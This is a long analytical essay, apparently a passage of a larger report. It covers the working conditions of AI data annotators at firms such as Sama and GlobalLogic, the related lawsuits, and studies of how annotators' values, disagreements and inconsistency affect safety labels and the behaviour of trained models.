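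These accounts show that the work has badly affected some people, unless the workers are lying or mistaken about the cause. They are much weaker evidence of how common the harm is. If the four people Perrigo interviewed were right about themselves, the work harmed at least 11 per cent of the group of 36. The true share could be anywhere from 11 to 100 per cent, because people who suffered may be more willing to talk to a journalist, or the most badly affected may be too unwell or afraid to.

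Lawsuits have the same problem on a larger scale. Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000 Kenyan* (2026) mentions a 2024 suit alleging severe PTSD, depression and anxiety among 140 people who had moderated Meta's content at Sama. If the allegations are correct, at least 70 per cent of the moderators became ill if there were 200 of them, and at least 14 per cent if there were 1,000. Even the lower figure would be alarming for an office job, but a company deciding how many counsellors to hire would need to know which figure is closer to the true rate. The moderators also viewed videos and photographs, so their rate of illness may not apply to people who only read text.

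*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, and 86 per cent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer, so many who needed a therapist might have struggled to pay for one.

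Unpaid waiting lowers workers' effective hourly pay. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight, but only 30 per cent said they were paid for this time. A worker with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn about $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

These figures are more useful than a handful of interviews, but they describe only the people who answered. A union survey may attract workers with grievances, which would overstate the harm, and may miss people who left the industry because of the work, which would understate it. No one can tell from the answers which bias is stronger. Figures on pay and insurance also don't measure psychological injury, even if money worries make it worse.

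To measure the injury, researchers would need to assess everyone a company hired, including those who later quit, once at hiring and again some months later. They would also need a comparison group with similar pay and pressure but harmless material, because it's otherwise hard to separate the effects of reading about torture from those of low pay, long hours and insecure work. An outsourcing firm like Sama could have supplied such a group, since some of its employees labelled ordinary images. Ephantus Kanyugi, the Data Labelers Association's vice-president, described both kinds of harm to AFP. He had to zoom in on dead people's wounds to outline them for an AI system, but he also blamed 20-hour days for eye problems, back problems, anxiety and depression. Counselling alone wouldn't fix the problems caused by long hours.

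### What workers agree to

If adults accept dangerous work knowing what it involves, as firefighters do, their employer has a partial defence when they are hurt. Many annotators didn't know what their work would involve. Sawyer said that her job title and description didn't mention content moderation and that nobody asked her to sign a consent form. Berhane Gebrekidan told CBS News that she thought she had been hired to translate, but she ended up reviewing material that showed dismembered bodies and victims of drone attacks. Some of Sama's Facebook moderators from other African countries reportedly learned what the work was only after signing their contracts and moving to Nairobi.

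A vague job title might be innocent, because annotation projects change quickly and a recruiter may not know what a client will send in six months. But a company can tell workers when the material changes and let them decide again whether to do the work. That seems especially important when the material describes child abuse, since few people can predict how they will react to reading about it every day until they have done it for a while.

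Confidentiality agreements make it harder for workers to warn others. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who works for five labelling platforms from her home in Colombia, told AFP that one employer had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work, but she couldn't name it because of an agreement she had signed. Companies have good reasons to keep users' conversations and unreleased models secret. Those reasons don't obviously justify making a worker hide who owes her money, or that a job advertised as writing involves looking at gore.

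Companies often reply that workers may skip anything they find distressing. Scale says this, and OpenAI believed it was true at Sama. The value of such a right depends on what happens to people who use it. Sama paid its workers a bonus for handling explicit material and extra for meeting targets such as speed, so skipping the worst passages could cost them money even if nobody punished them. A worker paid by the task may lose the fee, and one whose manager tracks performance may fear dismissal. Dismissal could be worse for a migrant worker. BHRRC's *Kenya*, a case history from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, cites a report that foreign moderators would have to leave the country if they lost their jobs.

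Google doesn't allow workers to skip tasks for lack of expertise, although they may add a note about the parts they don't understand. This rule doesn't by itself prevent them from skipping a description of a murder, but it puts them in another uncomfortable position. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined GlobalLogic in autumn 2024, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, though she wasn't an expert on the subject. She imagined someone who had just been diagnosed sitting in a car and reading what she had edited.

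Developers could set minimum conditions for their contractors' workers. Anthropic told AFP that it requires data labellers to be paid at least $16 an hour and has rules on the wellbeing of those who handle sensitive content. OpenAI said it has strict rules on safety and fair pay and acts when contractors break them. Google said it has a code of conduct and conducts regular audits. But a worker who can't name the client or speak publicly has few ways to report a contractor that breaks these rules.

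### Whether the jobs are better than the alternatives

A common defence of this work is that people choose it because their other options are worse. The Sama workers who protested when the OpenAI project ended would probably partly agree. Some GlobalLogic raters were glad to have work in a poor job market.

Sama, which marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company, made a stronger claim, that it had helped more than 50,000 people escape poverty. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, examines its claims that workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years and that it wanted people to move on to other jobs within two years. Even if the fourfold figure is accurate, it doesn't show how much of the rise was due to Sama. Many of the workers were presumably young, and young people's incomes tend to rise anyway. A Sama worker might go from earning $60 a month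 in casual work to $240 four years later, but a neighbour who never worked for Sama might go from $60 to $180 in the same period.

The defence also compares the job with having no job, but critics usually want the same job on better terms. Better terms needn't have cost OpenAI much. Ignoring tax, doubling the take-home pay of a worker on $1.32 an hour would have added about 11 per cent to the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama. On contracts worth $150,000, that is roughly $16,000, for a company reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion in early 2023.

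More plausibly, better conditions, or lawsuits to secure them, would drive clients away. Sama gave up content moderation in 2023 but continued to label AI data for Meta. The AI Incident Database records that in early 2026 workers said they had seen nudity, sex and people's bank cards in footage from Meta's smart glasses. Some of the people filmed didn't know they were being filmed. Meta paused the work and then ended the contract. AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reported the resulting job losses in April. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) put the number at 1,108 and reported that Sama had tried to keep the work. In November, TIME (2026) reported that Sama was going into liquidation.

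Because clients can move the work to another country, workers who speak up may lose their colleagues' jobs as well as their own, and governments have a reason to keep quiet about bad conditions. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. The risk of losing these jobs is a poor reason to leave conditions as they are and a better reason to make the client responsible wherever the work is done, since the client would then gain less by moving it to a country with less scrutiny.

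### Lawsuits and organising

In May 2022, Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Meta and Sama in Kenya, where courts have since been considering whether a client can be held responsible. His claims include human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and inadequate mental health support. Nothias (2026) explains in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that the companies' lawyers soon asked for an order to stop Motaung speaking about the case. Meta also argued that a Kenyan court had no power over it because it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland.

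A second case followed in March 2023, after Sama closed its moderation centre. The 183 moderators in the case allege unfair dismissal and say Meta told Majorel, the contractor that took over the work, not to hire anyone from Sama. According to BHRRC, none of the former Sama moderators who applied to Majorel got an interview. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators working for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union, the first for content moderators in Africa.

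Meta replied that it didn't employ the moderators. A judge disagreed and called Meta their "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. The court also ordered psychiatric and medical care for the moderators while the case continued. If other courts accept this reasoning, it could also affect AI companies. A developer that writes an annotator's guidelines, decides which answers are correct and supplies the software has a lot of control over the job. The more control it has, the less plausible it is for the developer to deny responsibility for the annotator's health.

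The moderators have gained little from these rulings so far. Mediation failed in 2023, and their lawyer accused the other side of stalling. The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that both cases could go ahead. But Capital News' *Kenya* (2026) reported that the employment court postponed another ruling in February 2026, which delayed the trial further. By then Motaung had been waiting nearly four years.

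Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, describes a claim against Meta and Sama for 120 million Kenyan shillings per person. Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, reports that more than 100 former workers want someone held accountable for conditions they call exploitative. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 450* reports that former workers on the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's Parliament for stronger protections. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged*.

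A related case shows why regulators can't simply get rid of the work. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group are suing Meta over posts that they say fuelled violence during the war in Tigray, including a campaign against a chemistry professor whom gunmen then murdered. Among other things, they want Meta to employ enough moderators who know the local languages, which would require more people to read death threats as part of their job.

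In the United States, GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025, after several complained about pay and called for better conditions. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, had joined the Alphabet Workers Union to campaign for sick leave, paid time off and affordable health care. "They just want docile annotators," he told AFP. GlobalLogic had been laying off raters since the start of the year, so the timing alone doesn't prove retaliation. Google said GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for its workers' conditions, much as OpenAI had said of Sama.

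European law doesn't help much either. Leila Chaibi, a left-wing member of the European Parliament, told AFP that neither the EU's AI regulation nor its directive on platform work mentions people who do this labelling. A separate directive would require companies to check for human rights abuses in their supply chains, but member states have been questioning it. In Kenya, which has no law on data annotation, the Data Labelers Association has been drawing up a code of conduct for the large platforms. The code would give workers an employment contract, fair pay, breaks, and psychological support if they see harmful material.

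### Whether bad conditions change the labels

Working conditions would also matter to users if tired, frightened or numb annotators gave different labels, and many workers think they do. In the American survey, 87 per cent said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for, and more than half of those with a time estimate for their tasks felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. One GlobalLogic rater's limit for reading, fact-checking and rating answers of about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15. If a task contained two such answers, reading them at an ordinary speed would take about four minutes, leaving 11 minutes to check facts instead of 26.

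Jackson-Artis said a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done" and not worry about what she was putting out. Workers who fear dismissal have a reason to obey such an instruction. They also have a reason not to ask about unclear cases, since asking takes time and may make them look slow.

This testimony describes working conditions and what workers believe, but it doesn't measure how much the labels changed. The effect would also depend on the kind of mistake, because many of the random mistakes made by hurried annotators would cancel out in a large dataset, while mistakes in the same direction would not.

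One passage at Sama shows how haste could cause the second kind. A worker had to label an explicit story about Batman's sidekick, Robin, which began with a rape but later made his consent ambiguous. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence, and the document that Perrigo saw contains no reply. A worker with two minutes might read only the beginning and label the story as sexual violence, while one who skimmed the end might not. If many workers read only the beginnings of long passages, the classifier would learn from those beginnings.

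Numbness could make labels more lenient. Asia told Koebler that after months of labelling pornography he felt nothing when he saw someone naked. An annotator in that state might rate a sexual image as milder than most users would. But an annotator made anxious by the work might label more strictly, seeing threats in harmless text or marking everything doubtful as unsafe to get it off the screen.

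Companies could test whether working conditions affect labels by giving annotators the same passages with randomly assigned time limits, or by mixing old passages into a worker's tasks every few months and checking whether the labels drift. They would also need to track who quits. If the people most disturbed by violent or sexual material leave first, the remaining team will judge it more leniently on average, even if no individual annotator has changed.

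## Do annotators under the same rules label differently?

Annotators given the same instructions disagree a lot. Where the disagreement comes from their own values, a company's choice of whom to hire can affect its model. But confusing instructions and careless work also cause disagreement, so it is hard to say how much comes from values.

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for four collections of online posts rated on four- or five-point scales. Annotators agreed unanimously on 36 per cent of the posts they rated for violence, 11 per cent of those they rated for acceptability, 2 per cent for hate speech and 0.5 per cent for offensiveness. The offensiveness figure is so low partly because about 32 people rated each of those posts, while only five or six rated each of the others. If every annotator had an independent 90 per cent chance of giving the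 usual rating, six of them would all give it 53 per cent of the time, but 32 would do so only 3 per cent of the time. The share of individual ratings that differed from the majority is more informative, and it ranged from 26 to 47 per cent.

### Four causes of disagreement

Suppose a guideline tells annotators to judge only the chatbot's answer, and to mark it unsafe if it insults a group. A user makes a nasty remark about a minority and asks for a joke, and the chatbot replies with the mild joke about the minority's cooking. Four annotators mark the answer unsafe, each for a different reason:

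- Ana has misread the rules and is judging the user's remark.
- Ben thinks that joking about people's food insults them, and the rule doesn't say whether it does.
- Chloe accepts that the joke isn't an insult as the company uses the word, but she thinks chatbots shouldn't joke about minorities at all.
- Dan is tired and clicked without reading, and next week he might pass the same joke.

A company that looks only at the labels can't tell these people apart, yet it should respond to each of them differently. A study can separate them if it collects more than one label per person:

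| Cause | How to detect it | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Misread rules | Include items that anyone who understood the task would get right | Train annotators or simplify the task |
| Ambiguous rules | Give a random half of the annotators a more precise rule and see whether they agree more | Rewrite the rule |
| Different values | Ask annotators for their own opinion separately from the label, and measure relevant beliefs | Decide whose values should count |
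| Careless or unstable answers | Show people the same item again later | Allow more time, or drop items on which nobody has a settled view |

A more precise rule might change Chloe's label as well as Ben's, if she decides to follow it, so the study also needs to ask for her opinion. Ambiguity and values also overlap. To define "insult" more precisely, a company has to decide whether jokes about food insult people, and annotators with different values would disagree about that.

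Repeated labels can do more than catch Dan. Let $p$ be the chance that a particular annotator marks the joke unsafe on any one occasion, and let $m$ be the average of $p$ across annotators. If people answer independently each time, one person gives the same answer twice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and two people chosen at random agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. Averaging the first expression over all annotators and subtracting the second gives

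$$\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement with others} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The gap between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other therefore measures how much they differ. The earlier vote of 70 to 30 for refusing the joke could come from a firmly divided group or from one in which everyone wavers to the same degree. In the divided group, each person always agrees with themselves, but two random people agree only 58 per cent of the time. In the wavering group, both rates are 58 per cent. A second round of votes can therefore distinguish the two groups, provided that people don't simply remember their first answers. The same test would help explain the agreement rate of 72.6 per cent among InstructGPT's annotators.

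### Beliefs and ratings of toxicity

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the clearest evidence that annotators' beliefs affect their labels. In the study, 641 Americans rated 15 social media posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts contained swearing, five used African American English and five were prejudiced against Black people. The participants also answered questions about their politics and their attitudes to race, free speech and other subjects.

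People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and less offensive (−0.51). The first correlation means that the scale accounts for about a third of the variation between people in how racist they found the posts. Conservatism predicted the racism ratings less well (−0.44). Race was a weaker predictor still. Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

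Participants with higher scores for racist beliefs or conservatism were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic, so they weren't more lenient about everything. A company that tried to correct for this by treating some annotators as lenient and others as strict would improve the ratings for one kind of post and worsen them for the other.

But the correlation of −0.57 probably overstates how much beliefs matter for ordinary labels. The scale partly measures whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the five posts says that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with that post won't call it racist. In a second study, which was more like ordinary annotation, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings for each. Racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings of anti-Black posts, but politics, race and gender were no longer significantly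 associated with those ratings.

Sap and colleagues also gave participants no definition of toxicity, because they wanted participants' own opinions. Their studies show that people with different beliefs label differently without a definition to follow, but not whether they would still do so after a company told them what counts as racist.

### How much group membership explains

Newer studies that cover a wider range of material find that knowing an annotator's background helps only modestly to predict their ratings. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (the most harmful). The researchers gave an example for each end of the scale, a question about the weather in Seattle and one about trafficking children across borders, and told participants to place everything else according to their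 own values. They deliberately chose many borderline requests.

Participants' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 per cent when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved self-harm or crime, explained 27 per cent. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Liberals had found the anti-Black posts in the earlier study more offensive, so their lower ratings here are another sign that the effect of politics depends on what people are judging.

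As Li and colleagues point out, the figure of 2.3 per cent is small partly because so much of the variation is between requests. Almost everyone, whatever their background, rates a request about child trafficking as more harmful than one about the weather. Small effects can still change the label of a borderline request. For example, suppose annotators fall into two groups of equal size, group membership explains 2.3 per cent of the variation in ratings of a single request, and the ratings follow a bell curve. If half of all annotators would call the request harmful, that includes about 56 per cent of one group and 44 per cent of the other, so the two majorities give opposite labels. If 90 per cent of all annotators would call it harmful, the figures are about 93 and 87 per cent, so the company gets the same majority label whichever group it hires.

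The results for culture are similar. Saakyan and colleagues found that cultural background improved predictions of safety ratings in six of their eight datasets, even after they accounted for demographic traits such as age, gender and ethnicity. Culture explained 5 per cent of the variation between raters on average, but this ranged from 0.4 to 18 per cent. Their method also measures only whether people from one part of the world are stricter overall, so it would show no difference if Brazilians were stricter than Swedes about religion but equally more relaxed about something else.

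Single items can divide cultures much more sharply. One comment asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". None of the eight annotators from countries with more secular values found it offensive, but all five from a group of more traditional countries did. With so few people per group, some of these splits will be due to chance. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that roughly 10 per cent of items divide cultures in this way. They counted an item if the probability that only one cultural group would find it unsafe was above 50 per cent. When they raised the threshold to 70 per cent, the share fell to about 3 per cent.

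Some recent data show almost no difference between groups. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 550 people to choose the better of two actions in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a colleague who is spreading lies. Ten people judged each of the 2,262 dilemmas. In dilemmas about empathy, participants in both England and the United States favoured the more empathetic action 42 per cent of the time. The figure was 41 per cent for women and 43 per cent for men. The largest gap on empathy was by age, with 47 per cent for people under 35 and 41 or 42 per cent for older groups.

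This is a reason not to assume that every demographic group has its own values. But most of the participants lived in Britain or America, and deciding whether to confront a colleague is different from deciding whether an answer is safe. The averages could also hide disagreements. If men preferred empathy in half of the dilemmas and women preferred it in the other half, both groups would have the same overall rate.

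A person's demographic group is only a rough guide to their beliefs. In the 2021 study, annotators' attitudes to race predicted their ratings much better than their own race did. A company that wants a range of judgements may therefore do better to ask applicants what they think than to balance its team by age and gender, although it would have to be careful about screening people for their political opinions.

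### Annotators with the same questions

The participants in these experiments mostly gave their own opinions, whereas paid annotators usually have rules. A Google dataset is closer to real safety work. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each of 123 Americans read all 350 and answered the same questions, including whether the conversation could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm, whether it incited hatred and whether it contained misinformation. Trust and safety experts also labelled every conversation, which gives a standard for comparison.

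Most annotation projects have three to five people label each item, so a dataset with more than 100 per item is valuable for studying disagreement, but its power to compare groups is limited. After the researchers removed 19 people for poor work, the four largest ethnic groups had between 21 and 25 members each. Detecting a difference between 56 and 44 per cent on a single conversation, with an 80 per cent chance of success, would take about 270 people in each group. It was also unclear which group agreed most among themselves, since it was Latino annotators by one measure and white annotators by two others.

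It is also hard to separate bad work from unusual opinions when removing annotators. Aroyo and colleagues dropped people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Existing labels split the conversations about evenly between safe and unsafe, so giving them all the same label is hard to defend. But someone who marked 90 per cent as unsafe could be either careless or very strict.

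Researchers mostly at Apple used this dataset to work out the rules that each annotator actually followed. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, did this in four steps:

1. They compiled a list of features that a conversation might have, such as a false claim presented as true or a chatbot changing the subject.
2. A language model recorded which features each conversation contained.
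3. For each annotator, a program looked for combinations of features that predicted when that person would mark a conversation unsafe.
4. The researchers compared these combinations with the ones that best predicted the experts' labels.

They first tested the method on cases where they knew the answer. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference from the labels alone. When they applied it to five language models without such instructions, the rules it found predicted 71 to 83 per cent of the labels. That is good for such simple rules, but it leaves 17 to 29 per cent of the labels unexplained.

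Some human annotators marked conversations unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot answered safely. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a misreading of the task, like Ana's. Other annotators objected to answers the experts had labelled safe, in which the chatbot changed the subject without rejecting a harmful remark or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute these disagreements to ambiguous rules, since the instructions didn't clearly say whether changing the subject was good enough.

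They also found differences between groups. When a user insisted the Earth was flat and the chatbot changed the subject to the wonders of nature and Mount Everest, millennials tended to mark the answer unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Annotators with a college education marked a suggestion of tea for a cough as unsafe, apparently because it could pass for medical advice, while those with less education marked it safe. These look like differences in values but could also be differences in knowledge. Someone who thinks tea is harmless and someone who worries the cough is pneumonia may care equally about the user's health.

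The method also has trouble separating misreadings from values. An annotator who marks a polite reply to a hateful remark as unsafe may have judged the wrong part of the conversation or may think that politeness condones the remark, and the label would be the same either way. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree about but not why, and suggest asking annotators to explain their labels in future. They also appear to have used the labels of all 123 annotators, including the 19 whom Google's researchers had removed, so some of the rules may describe people who were barely reading.

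### Answers that change

People often give different answers when they judge the same thing twice. The political scientist Philip Converse found in the 1960s that many Americans changed their answers to the same political questions almost at random over time, as if they had no settled opinion and answered just to be cooperative. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the same is true of much of the feedback used to train chatbots.

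In PRISM, a dataset in which people rated answers in their own chatbot conversations, some people gave different scores to identical answers. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". It's hard to think of a value that would explain this. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. This person may have seen the answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other, in which case the scores do reflect something about what the person cares about.

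The researchers classified 44 such cases and judged that 25 of them (57 per cent) reflected no real preference. That share doesn't apply to ratings in general, because the researchers picked only cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points.

The researchers also used the PluriHarms ratings to study wording. They compared the ratings that each annotator gave to two differently worded requests that were considered equivalent. The two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 71 per cent of cases, but by more than 30 in 17 per cent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The percentages could easily be different for other requests, because they come from only three pairs, which one researcher judged to be equivalent.

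The paper's most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests. The details do not seem to support the stronger conclusion that a few unreliable people were deciding nearly a fifth of the labels.

PluriHarms annotators rated each request only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues couldn't measure whether annotators changed their minds. The researchers instead grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and counted an annotator as inconsistent if their ratings varied almost as much within themes as across a random selection of requests. But the requests on a theme ranged from innocent to dangerous. An annotator who carefully gave 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and 90 to a request for methods could therefore look much less consistent than one who gave 80 to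 anything that mentioned self-harm.

This may partly explain why the more consistent half of the annotators rated 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take the difference as evidence that unstable annotators are more permissive. It could also mean that some "consistent" annotators reacted to alarming subjects without paying much attention to what the user wanted.

The 18.6 per cent figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. According to the paper's appendix, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The figure probably combines the two, since together they make 28 requests, or 18.7 per cent. Removing only the less consistent half would then have changed 17 verdicts, or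 about 11 per cent. Many of the requests were borderline, so removing a random half would also have changed some verdicts, and only the changes beyond that number are an effect of inconsistency.

Unstable answers still matter. The boron and "Hello" examples are real, and a company that records each judgement only once can't detect such cases. The researchers also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a company couldn't solve the problem by avoiding certain kinds of people. Having annotators judge the same item again wouldn't reveal every problem, because an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the company meant "kind", will give the same wrong answer each time.

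### An experiment that would settle the matter

The existing studies that measured beliefs in detail gave people no rules, and the one that used common questions had small groups and no planned repeats. A better experiment would have people from several groups label the same items more than once under the same guidelines.

The researchers would first measure participants' attitudes to subjects such as race, religion and free speech, since they can't assign beliefs at random. Within each attitude group, they would randomly give some people no rules, some a short rule such as "mark insulting answers as unsafe", and others a detailed guideline with examples like Surge AI's. Everyone would then label the same jokes, refusals and other answers, including some clear cases to catch misreadings and many borderline ones. Afterwards, they would say which answers they personally thought were acceptable.

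Each annotator would also label some items a second time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, in a different session if possible and otherwise with at least 20 other items in between. They calculate that repeating 5 per cent of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would add only $250.

If the groups differed without rules but gave nearly the same labels under the detailed guideline, the company's rules would be overriding annotators' values. If the groups still differed on borderline items, even though their members labeled the clear cases correctly and labeled repeated items consistently, the annotators' values would be affecting the labels. A detailed guideline might also raise agreement within every group by about as much as between groups, which would suggest that vague rules had been causing much of the disagreement.

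The experiment should also vary what happens to people who break the rules. Someone doing an hour of paid research can ignore a guideline they dislike and lose very little, but an annotator whose job depends on matching gold labels can't. Companies could run this version with the annotators, guidelines and items they already have.

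## Do annotators' differences reach the finished model?

When annotators' values change their labels, users may not notice. A reward model may average the differences away, a larger group may outvote a smaller one, or a developer may throw out labels that don't match the majority. But training can also enlarge a difference, turning a modest majority among annotators into a nearly uniform answer from the model.

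### How training can enlarge a majority

Take the vote in which 70 of 100 annotators preferred refusing to telling the mild joke. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap between the two answers is the logarithm of 70/30. Tuning then maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for departing from the original model. If it fully succeeds, the odds of a refusal are

$$\frac{\pi(\text{refusal})}{\pi(\text{joke})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{refusal})}{\pi_0(\text{joke})} \times \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{refusal}} - r_{\text{joke}}}{\beta}\right)$$

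At this point, making refusals slightly more likely would increase the penalty as much as the reward. Suppose the original model was equally likely to refuse or joke, so the first fraction on the right is 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the odds of refusing become $(70/30)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1. The model almost never tells the joke, although 30 per cent of the annotators wanted it to. With $\beta = 1$, it would tell the joke 30 per cent of the time.

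| Annotators who prefer the refusal | Refusals by the model if β = 1 | Refusals by the model if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 44% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% |
| 56% | 56% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% |

The choice of annotators matters most when opinion is closely divided. If 56 per cent of one group and 44 per cent of another prefer a refusal, a model trained on the first group's labels would refuse 92 per cent of the time, and one trained on the second group's only 8 per cent. If the figures were 93 and 87 per cent, both models would refuse almost every time, and users could not tell which group had labelled the data.

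Real training is less extreme than this. The calculation assumes only two possible answers, a reward model that recovers the votes exactly, and tuning that continues until it reaches the best possible result. In practice, a reward model estimates the gap from a few labels on similar requests, and engineers usually stop tuning well before that point. There are also thousands of ways to word a joke or a refusal, and a good joke may outscore a clumsy refusal. The starting odds matter too. If the original model was 100 times more likely to joke than to refuse, the final odds of a refusal would be about 48 to 1 instead of 4,800 to 1.

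### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Researchers can measure the effect directly by training copies of a model on different people's labels. *GRASP* (2023) cites work from 2020 in which raters' first language, age and education affected how well programs trained on their labels detected abuse. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), reports the most detailed test with language models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to prompts about gender. Participants scored toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities on a five-point scale, and all used the same definitions. An uncensored model wrote the responses, sometimes after being told to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy.

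Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did. The paper's figure of 18 per cent refers to the odds of a higher toxicity rating, so if half the women called a response toxic, about 45 per cent of the men would. Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals, and Black participants gave higher ones than white participants. Toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly between conservatives and liberals or between Black and white participants, and Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly on any measure.

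Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation to train copies of seven small uncensored models on one group's ratings at a time. They used equal numbers of ratings from the groups they were comparing. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, liberals' ratings produced scores 0.049 higher than conservatives', and white participants' ratings produced scores 0.046 higher than Black participants'.

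The differences between groups reached these models, but they were fairly small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

Oddly, conservatives and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on which of two responses is better, so rating everything one point higher would barely change the result. The groups may have ranked the responses differently, or one group's ratings may have been less consistent. Or GPT-4o-mini, which scored the models, may have a standard for emotional awareness closer to that of white liberals. Two human experts checked its scores on 50 responses and agreed about 85 per cent of the time, but that sample is too small to rule this out.

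The differences could also be partly due to chance. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and all seven models learned from the same ratings. The similar results across models show that the effect doesn't depend on one model, but another 138 people might have produced a different result. A good control would be to train models on two random samples from the same group and see how much those models differ.

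The way the researchers combined the ratings had larger effects:

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Toxicity labels kept | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each response | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Took the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Kept one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | About 260 | −0.039 |

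Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority votes suppress minority views. The number of labels may partly explain their results. Keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many labels as keeping one per response, while requiring unanimity discards about 85 per cent of the responses. It can't be the whole explanation, since averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating. Each response also had only about three raters, choosing among five ratings, so there was often no majority. If three people gave a response 1, 3 and 5, the researchers picked one of these ratings at random. That probably explains why using the most common rating worked little better than using one person's.

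A model could become less toxic by learning only what nearly everyone agreed on, so lower toxicity doesn't show that minority views affected it. To find out whether minorities had more influence, the researchers would have to ask them whether they preferred the new model's answers.

The training algorithm also mattered more than who did the rating. When Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimisation reduced toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimisation reduced it by only 0.020. A company that changed its annotators and its algorithm at the same time would have trouble telling which one had affected its model.

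### Opinions on subjects nobody rated

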